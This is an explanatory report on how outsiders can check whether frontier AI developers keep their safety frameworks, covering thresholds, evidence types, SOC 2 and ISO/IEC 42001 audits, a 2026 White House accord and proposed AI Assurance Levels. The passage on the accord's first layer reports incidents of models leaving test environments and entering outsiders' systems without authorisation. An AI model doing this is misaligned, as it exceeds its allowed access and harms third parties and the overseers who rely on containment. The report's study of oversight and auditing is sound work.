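# Verifying that an AI developer's internal safety program actually works

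## What a safety framework is and what checking it involves

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for, which test results call for which safeguards, and who decides whether a model goes ahead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability.

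To carry out a framework, a company needs a safety program, which includes staff, tests, filters, sign-offs, and people willing to delay a launch. Anyone can download the framework, but the program runs inside the company, so a regulator or auditor needs access to check whether it works. Proposals differ mainly over who should check: auditors the company hires, independent auditors with deep access to its systems, or public inspectors.

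### What the frameworks contain

Safety frameworks cover a few extreme risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is limited to risks of severe harm, meaning harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

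Many of the promises are what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which require the company to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated capability. Typically the company first tests the model without its protections and compares the result with a capability threshold, a description of what a dangerous model could do. If the model is over the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then analyses the remaining risk, often after red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.

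The thresholds are mostly prose, and their wording varies by developer. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices (people with basic relevant technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold but limits it to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". A model could plausibly meet one of these thresholds but not another.

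OpenAI runs automated tests on a model, with preset scores that indicate it may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by biologists. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. Safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and securing its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it without the protections.

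Someone must then decide whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as risky, the board and an oversight trust must also approve. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". At OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, people responsible for the company's commercial success also make the final decision on safety.

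Not every framework has all these parts. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capability during testing.

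### An example promise

A safety framework might promise that the company will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and will not release a model above a set threshold without named safeguards. OpenAI's commitment on biology comes closest to this promise. It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The commitment has already mattered in practice. OpenAI reports that its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it then set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls.

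The example is firmer than much of what companies have committed to. OpenAI describes its list of safeguards as illustrative and warns against treating it as a checklist. Google may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches the capability level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy in which the company postponed setting both the threshold and the safeguards for certain worrying capabilities until a later version. The phrase "every new model" also needs a definition. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model it has fine-tuned from one already found to be below the threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

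Suppose the company announces that it has kept the promise for its latest model. Outsiders can read in the accompanying report that testing took place, but only the company knows whether the tests finished before the launch decision, which version the testers used, how hard they tried, and whether the summary omits discouraging results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders can't answer these questions by trying the public product, because it has refusals and filters in place and the threshold concerns what the model could do without them.

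Some of the secrecy is justified. Detailed results from a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses to protect safety or intellectual property. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that directors, senior managers and many employees, like the public, may be unable to tell whether their company follows its framework.

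### Four questions about one promise

Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards institute, security assessors determine whether controls, the specific steps meant to prevent or catch a failure, are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Checking an AI developer's safety framework involves those three questions and a fourth, whether the framework was any good to begin with.

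Checking whether the framework is well designed means, for the example promise, asking whether the threshold is set at the right level, whether the tests could detect a model above it, and whether the named safeguards, if implemented, would stop a determined person. A test of textbook questions might fail to detect that a model can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to elicit a model's capabilities.

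To determine whether the company has put its framework in place, the checker looks for a working set of biology tests, staff who can run them, filter software that has been built and not just planned, and an official who must sign off on a release and has the authority to refuse.

A checker also needs to establish whether the framework operates every time it should. Auditors call this operating effectiveness, and it needs evidence covering a period. The checker would want a full list of the models released over a year, for example, with a dated test result from before each release and proof that the safeguards were running on launch day and stayed on. Anthropic (2026) lists different kinds of shortfalls from the first year of its own policy. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out capability, such as taking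 the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from all of the shortfalls minimal. A checker could find the late tests by comparing dates, but the files would show the weak tests simply as completed.

A company could follow its safety framework to the letter and still fail to reduce risk, because attackers might find a way around its filters. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a framework prevented, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how much effort skilled testers need to break the safeguards and how much useful help they get once they have. Whether a framework reduces risk also depends on the baseline. Google takes into account what other public models can already do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that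 overall risk does not meaningfully rise. By this reasoning, the safeguards a model needs can change as other models are released, even if the model itself stays the same.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework promises, while an adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. For the biological weapons promise, a compliance reviewer would check that the tests and safeguards exist and that the company used them for every release. An adequacy reviewer would examine the threshold, the quality of the tests and the choice of safeguards. Showing that risk fell requires both reviews and evidence of how well the safeguards withstood attack.

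The distinction matters because a compliance reviewer measures the company against a policy the company wrote. After the three-day overrun, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but it also means that the same delay would no longer be a breach, and a compliance reviewer would have nothing to report. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. One of those five revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer must first work out which version applied on the day of a release.

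Companies divide the work of checking differently. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, which it says does not cover "substantive outcomes". It has a separate arrangement for outsiders to criticise the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. This second review is compulsory only when a report covers models past a high threshold for automating AI research and has significant redactions, or when the company's oversight trust asks for one. Google plans to assess at least once a year whether its framework is appropriate and whether the company is following it, and to send the results to its own governance bodies.

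Homewood and colleagues warn that when commitments are vague, a compliance review may become a box-ticking exercise, or the reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. One remedy they discuss is to translate each commitment into specific controls, so that a reviewer can check whether each one exists. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case, the company's argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The five controls for this objective include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. For the biological weapons promise, one control might be a release system that blocks a launch until someone attaches the signed test report. This makes checking far easier, but the company, or a firm it pays, writes the list of controls, so the company can pass easily if the list is undemanding.

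### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

The order in the table reflects how far a checker has to take the company's word.

| Evidence | What it would be for the example promise | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' statements | A signed declaration that the company tested every model before release | Managers may be mistaken, or may shade the truth |
| Documents | The written testing procedure, organisation charts, board minutes | They show the intended process, from which staff may have drifted |
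| Interviews | Testers describe what they did before the last launch | Staff may hold back out of loyalty, fear of retaliation or concern for their pay |
| Sampled records | Dated results, approvals and system logs for a selection of releases | The lapse may lie outside the sample, or the company may have left a model off the list |
| Repeating the test | The checker runs the biology tests on the model with its refusals removed | It shows what the model can do, and not whether the company tested it in time |
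| Unannounced inspection | The checker arrives without warning to see whether the filters are on and the sign-offs genuine | It captures one moment, and needs legal power or standing consent |

Much of this follows Homewood and colleagues, who sort sources into four tiers, from structural ones such as organisation charts and signed statements up to technical ones such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests. They expect the structural tier alone to give limited assurance that a company actually complies, and the technical tier to give the most. They leave out surprise visits because they are writing about reviews that companies volunteer for. The argument for ranking such visits highest is that every other method gives the company time to prepare.

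The ranking is rough. An interview can reveal a workaround that appears in no record, and thoroughness matters as well as method. NIST has assessors examine, interview and test, and lets them vary the depth and coverage of each, so a careful reading of documents may be worth more than a cursory test. Coverage matters when checking a promise about every model. If a company made twenty releases in a year and skipped the test for one, a checker who sampled five at random would have a one in four chance of finding the omission. Stronger evidence also costs more and exposes more secrets. Homewood and colleagues rate logs and test results as highly confidential, and add that staff who know a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues similarly grade whole audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

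### Why privacy law is a useful precedent

Privacy regulators have faced a similar problem for years. US authorities have settled cases with orders that require a company to run an internal privacy program and have an outside firm report on it, European authorities approve the internal data rules of multinational groups, and private bodies sell privacy seals. In each case an outsider vouches for a program that the company runs, and later events have sometimes shown how reliable that assurance was. A method of checking that failed for privacy is unlikely to do better for AI, which is the harder case. AI systems change faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The harms may also be rarer and much larger. Privacy failures are common enough that a clean report can be compared with records of breaches and complaints, whereas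 a biological attack on the scale OpenAI has in mind might be the first sign that anything was wrong. Standards are also less settled. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the outside review it wants for its Risk Reports, and Google concedes that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

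## The case for company controls and hired professional auditors

The least intrusive way to check a safety program is to leave the work to the company, its board of directors and an auditor the company hires. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to this arrangement on 29 September 2026, when their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

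One of the companies came up with the idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had around the time of a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

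### Why leave the checking to companies?

The signatories begin from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A practical argument for this is that a developer's staff can watch a model during training, know which versions exist, and can stop work the same day if something looks wrong. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal*. An outside inspector would have struggled to act as fast. But outsiders can't tell from that one case how many similar concerns OpenAI or its rivals have judged minor and let pass.

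Defenders of this approach also argue that the law moves too slowly for such complex and changeable systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which they can do without waiting for a legislature. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law, so the voluntary version could serve as a trial run. The administration prefers this order. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, companies that can tighten their standards quickly can also loosen them quickly.

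No one would have to invent auditing from scratch, either. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards of competence, independence and quality in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind.

Companies also need a reason to take the checks seriously when nobody can fine them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. A failure can damage a company's reputation, but only if other people find out about it. Rivals can test each other's public products and have a strong motive to publicise failures, but they can't see whether a competitor skipped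 a test before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious than Trump and told reporters on the day of the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

### The four layers

Companies that sign the Accord promise to set up four layers of controls and audits, each of which should catch failures in the one before it. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the fullest account of the wording.

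The first layer is internal controls. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as example areas. It also requires that models not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this last requirement to recent incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outsiders' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models got beyond their test environments. Controls in this layer should catch dangerous abilities or behaviour in the model itself. For the biological weapons promise, they would include the tests and the block on any launch without a signed report.

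The second safeguard is an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed. It looks for controls that exist but have failed, such as a release block that engineers have learned to override. For example, the team could compare the list of launches with the dates on the test reports. It has better access than any outsider is likely to get, but its members work for the same managers as the people they check and may have the same blind spots as those people.

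In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. This should reveal failures that the internal team missed or did not report. For example, the auditor could choose its own sample of launches and ask for the original test results instead of the team's summary.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find. The committee should catch managers who receive bad news and do nothing. Zuckerberg stressed after the signing that the boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Directors can demand an explanation when a test is late, but few are likely to recognise a weak test. No further layer checks the committee, and none of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to the public or to a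 regulator.

Several layers of checking can catch failures that a single layer would miss. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the committee would each miss one failure in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one failure in 125 would get past all three. In practice their mistakes would often be related because the auditor may work from logs that the internal team compiled, and the committee reads what the other two send it. If all three rely on the same faulty log, the combined miss rate stays close to one in five. The value of the third layer therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor can gather its own evidence.

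The phrase "operating as intended" also limits what the internal team and the external auditor can find, because it defines both their tasks and the company decides what it intends. A biology test made up of easy textbook questions could operate as intended before every launch. The Accord calls for "robust" internal controls, which gives a demanding auditor some room to criticise a weak test, but it doesn't define the word. As written, the third layer is a compliance review with evidence on operating effectiveness, and a review of whether the controls are adequate would be optional.

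The arrangement closely resembles how US listed companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers assess their own controls over financial reporting, an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls at larger companies, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, will know that system well because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces it (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). But the Accord lacks the supports that the financial system has, which include detailed accounting rules, a public body that inspects the auditors, and penalties for executives who sign false statements.

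### Deadlines

The Accord originally had no timeline. On 3 December the companies met the task force and agreed to five dated steps, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list of six companies now includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team may run the same controls that it checks |
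| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and how much it must examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the full set of controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides what counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

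The order of these steps is awkward for an auditor, because companies must hire one by the end of December but have until the end of January to put in place the standards it would presumably check. The board committees should also meet by the end of January. Unless an auditor started early, its first report to the directors could cover a few weeks of evidence at most. That would be enough to comment on the design of the controls but not on how reliably they work. The commitment to hold the meeting is also weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

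The description of the auditor's job also changed between the two documents. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls were operating as intended. In December, the White House said both the internal team and the external auditor were there "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models directly. An accounting firm could assess controls with some technical help, but watching the models directly requires people who know how to test a frontier model.

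A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Rivals, customers or the press may notice if it fails to announce a roadmap, but it can easily sign a contract with an auditor on time, even if the contract covers little work.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Technology companies already hire outsiders to examine their controls, and business customers often insist on seeing the results. In the United States, these usually come as a SOC 2 report, an attestation in which an accountant gives an opinion on statements by the company's managers. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria.

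The company first chooses which of its systems the SOC 2 report will cover. Every report includes security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Managers then write a description of the system, list the controls they use to meet the AICPA's criteria, and sign a management assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.

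A licensed accounting firm tests what the managers have asserted. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on the design of the controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditors interview staff, watch procedures, inspect records and sometimes repeat a control themselves. If the company says that a manager approves every software change, the auditors pick a sample of changes and look for the approvals. The Type 2 report lists the controls, the tests and any exceptions, and the firm qualifies its opinion if the failures are serious enough. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

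A regulator could learn a good deal from a Type 2 report about who can reach an AI developer's model weights and whether the company promptly removes access when people leave. But none of the five subjects concerns whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A report on the system that serves paying customers may also leave out the research systems where staff train and test unreleased models, and the incidents behind the Accord's clause on hacking began in test environments.

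The method is more adaptable than the SOC 2 criteria. Under US professional standards, an accountant can examine almost any assertion by managers if suitable criteria exist to measure it against. An AI developer could assert that it completed its biology tests before every launch in 2027, and the auditor could check a sample of launches against dated records, much as it does with software changes. Assessors have used attestation similarly under US privacy orders. This is the most convincing part of the claim that existing practice can be adapted quickly, because accountants are good at checking lists, dates and approvals. To judge whether the tests were hard enough, they would need biologists, AI specialists and agreed criteria.

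### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The other model is certification against an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 reference controls, and a company may leave some out if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability.

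A certification body, the firm that issues the certificate, carries out the audit in two stages. It first reviews the documents to see whether the company is ready. It then interviews staff and samples records to find out whether staff follow the system in practice. The company must correct any major failures before it receives the certificate, which lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeats the full audit before renewal.

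The certificate applies to the management system and not to any model, so it doesn't assure customers about how a model will behave. The standard requires a company to decide how much risk it will accept and to act consistently with that decision, but it doesn't set the level. Two developers with very different thresholds for biological weapons could both pass. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, well before its models broke into outside systems during tests. The certificate may still have been deserved, because a company can run a sound process for managing risk and still leave a test environment connected to the internet.

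### How accreditation works

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certification bodies that issue ISO certificates. They examine a certification body's procedures, its staff's qualifications and its safeguards against bias, read files from past audits, and watch its auditors at work. They return periodically and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. An accredited certification body may not certify a management system that it helped to design. ISO/IEC 42006, a supplementary standard from 2025, sets out what certification bodies need to know to audit AI management systems. Firms without accreditation can also issue certificates, so a buyer has to look for the accreditation body's mark.

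Only accounting firms licensed by US state boards may sign SOC 2 reports. Another accounting firm reviews a sample of each firm's work, normally every three years. The AICPA's code of conduct sets independence rules, including limits on financial ties to clients.

Both systems let readers trust an auditor they have never met, which would be valuable for AI. But an accreditation body can only judge a firm against a standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers little of the specialist work in a frontier developer's safety program. Accreditation shows that a firm can audit an AI management system, but not whether its staff could get a model to reveal dangerous biological knowledge or recognise when the developer's own testers had made only a half-hearted attempt.

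### Adding technical tests

The AICPA and AIUC, a company that writes standards and arranges insurance for AI agents, have recently announced a joint offering meant to close part of this gap. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as handling a customer's refund, with little supervision. Desai describes the offering as established assurance practice plus technical testing of the agents, with new tests every quarter as risks change.

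Repeated testing addresses a weakness in both older approaches. A SOC 2 report describes a period that has ended, and a management-system auditor may spend most of the visit on records. Testers who attack the product every three months can find that a safeguard has stopped working even when the paperwork is in order. At a frontier developer, such testing would provide some evidence on whether safeguards reduce risk.

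Quarterly tests of an agent wouldn't cover the whole biological weapons promise, though. The testers would also need access, before launch, to the model with its refusals removed. Three months is also a long gap for systems that change this fast. AIUC-1 is aimed at businesses that want to buy or insure an agent, and they worry mainly about problems such as leaked data or bad advice to customers, which safety frameworks were not written to address.

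### The auditors' complaints about the Accord

Some of the Accord's sharpest critics stand to profit from it. Desai mainly objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

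Desai imagines an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks fell outside the scope. If the same firm helped design the controls, it is also assessing its own work. In another of Desai's examples, an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability, and the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. The board committee can act on the problem only if the evaluator's report still describes it accurately. If the report has been softened, the committee may oversee the wrong repair.

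Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditor's work. Reports should state what the auditor examined and what it excluded. Desai also wants two kinds of expertise, because neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to weigh evidence about controls.

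Another auditor makes a commercial version of the argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument is sound, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to produce bad news. A developer that only needs to have hired someone by 31 December therefore has two reasons to choose the cheaper firm.

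These firms have a financial interest in the answer. Schellman provides the accredited services that Desai recommends, as the article discloses, and rules on qualifications could shut out competitors that lack accreditation, including small research groups with more experience of testing frontier models. The large accounting firms also see a business opportunity. By early November, EY, which sells assurance, was advising directors to take a more active part in overseeing AI (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). The gaps in the Accord are real, but the auditors' interest is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy. Accreditation and rules against conflicts of interest would exclude some bad auditors, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

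They would also leave open how much the auditor may see. Two developers could both hire an external auditor by the Accord's deadline but grant very different access. One could give the firm two weeks with policy documents and a few managers, while the other could let evaluators test an unreleased model with its refusals removed and read the internal messages about the launch decision.

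## The case for independent auditors with deep access

Two papers argue that auditors can't vouch for a safety program unless they see much of what the company sees. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues described how an outsider could review whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader system called frontier AI auditing, in which auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with regulations, industry standards and its own policies. Several people worked on both papers.

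The argument starts from companies' secrecy, some of which Brundage and colleagues accept as justified. They expect confidential evidence to become more important over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, so outsiders who test the public product will learn less. Companies may also publish less about their defences as criminals and hostile states misuse the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case for letting evaluators see what the company can't publish.

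If the public can't see the evidence, someone with the expertise to interpret it and no stake in the result has to examine it for them. A company's own staff have the expertise, but they may face pressure to sign off before a launch date. Brundage and colleagues think governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, so they want private auditors to do the work under rules that governments set. Some of the paper's contributors have a stake in this proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify technology and could win auditing work.

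The paper's best evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss comes from government testers. Before some past releases, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But they were testing models, which is a narrower job than checking whether a company keeps its promises.

### Why testing one model is not enough

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, all of which could affect the promise on biological weapons. Developers keep many versions of their models, including previews for partners and versions adapted for one customer, so the flagship may have passed its biology tests while a partner's preview was never tested. Settings also change, so if an engineer loosens a filter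 in March, a finding from February may no longer hold even though the model is the same. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may answer it in pieces across several. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but its stored weights badly, in which case a thief could run the model without filters.

For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company: its models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a training run the company never mentioned would still have used its chips.

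The timing of outside tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught recent incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research stands to gain from this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, but the point about timing holds regardless.

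### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood and colleagues break a compliance review into six decisions and suggest three options for each. "Big Four" in the table means the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with a firm that tests AI models | Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
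| Information | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also day-to-day messages, system logs and the reviewer's own tests |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn key promises into a short list of controls | Turn promises into a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish the summary and share detailed results privately |
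| Effect on releases | None | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The two kinds of firm are paired because each has expertise the other lacks. The paper rates the Big Four high on risk management, compliance reviews and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Model-testing organisations such as METR know frontier models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared. A joint team could cover both areas, although the company may find it harder to hold anyone responsible if the team misses something. The choice of auditors also depends on the access they will get, since there is little point in paying for AI specialists who may read only organisation charts.

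The paper also considers scoring each process on a five-step maturity scale, from improvised to excellent, but sets this aside as more than a compliance review needs. The company would have to define several levels of performance, when only one of them separates compliance from a breach.

A minimalist review would provide very little assurance on biological weapons. An accounting firm could read the signed statement that testing took place, and the company could then announce that it had undergone, or even passed, a review. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version on their first attempt. Because the minimalist version reveals so little, the more ambitious one is a better place to start.

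Even the comprehensive version leaves the company with a lot of control. The company would define the key areas in advance, and the paper allows it to act only on the findings it agrees with. A developer that disputed a finding about its biology tests could therefore launch anyway. Annual timing is a weakness too, because a reviewer who arrives in December may find that a model released in January has already been replaced. The paper considers reviews triggered by each release. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, so a review before every launch would encourage good behaviour when it matters most. But these reviews could also delay launches, and the paper predicts that companies would resist them.

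### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it. An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | Example conclusion, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model through a software interface, with filters on or off; an organisation chart; signed statements; a few internal papers | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
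| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key models; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | We reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that this release went through the required gate |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; the right to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | We can see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size |
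| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

An auditor at AAL-1 can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring conflicts between a company's policy and its documents. But the auditor can't tell at this level whether staff do what the documents say. If the written procedure requires a biology test before launch and the managers say it happened, the auditor largely has to accept that. The auditor may also miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out, and models the company hasn't mentioned. The paper counts METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. For that review, METR saw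 the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked staff questions.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can check whether a company does what its documents say, which makes it the important step up for a regulator who wants to know whether a safety program is real. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can detect sloppy work, selective reporting of favourable results, and departures from policy, but only in the areas examined. The auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company isn't lying, and so could miss problems elsewhere, secret training runs and careful fraud. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

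At AAL-3, the auditor should catch most concealment, including large hidden training runs. Several accredited auditors would stay for years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. The remaining dangers are collusion among several parties and deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand both, for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would assume that the other might cheat. Auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and pay rewards to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing power. They could still miss an evasion technique that nobody had thought of.

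Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. If a government required either level today, no auditor could provide it.

### Auditing the promise on biological weapons

Suppose a developer made 12 releases last year and says it kept the promise each time. An auditor aiming for AAL-2 could turn the promise into six controls.

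| Control | Record that would prove it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enter every new model in a register | The register, with dates | Builds a separate list from other records and compares the two |
| Testers finish the biology tests before the launch decision | Raw results with times and the exact version tested | Compares the times with the decision, and repeats one test |
| Testers make a set minimum effort to draw out the model's abilities | The test plan, the number of attempts and the hours worked | Asks a biologist and an AI specialist to judge the effort |
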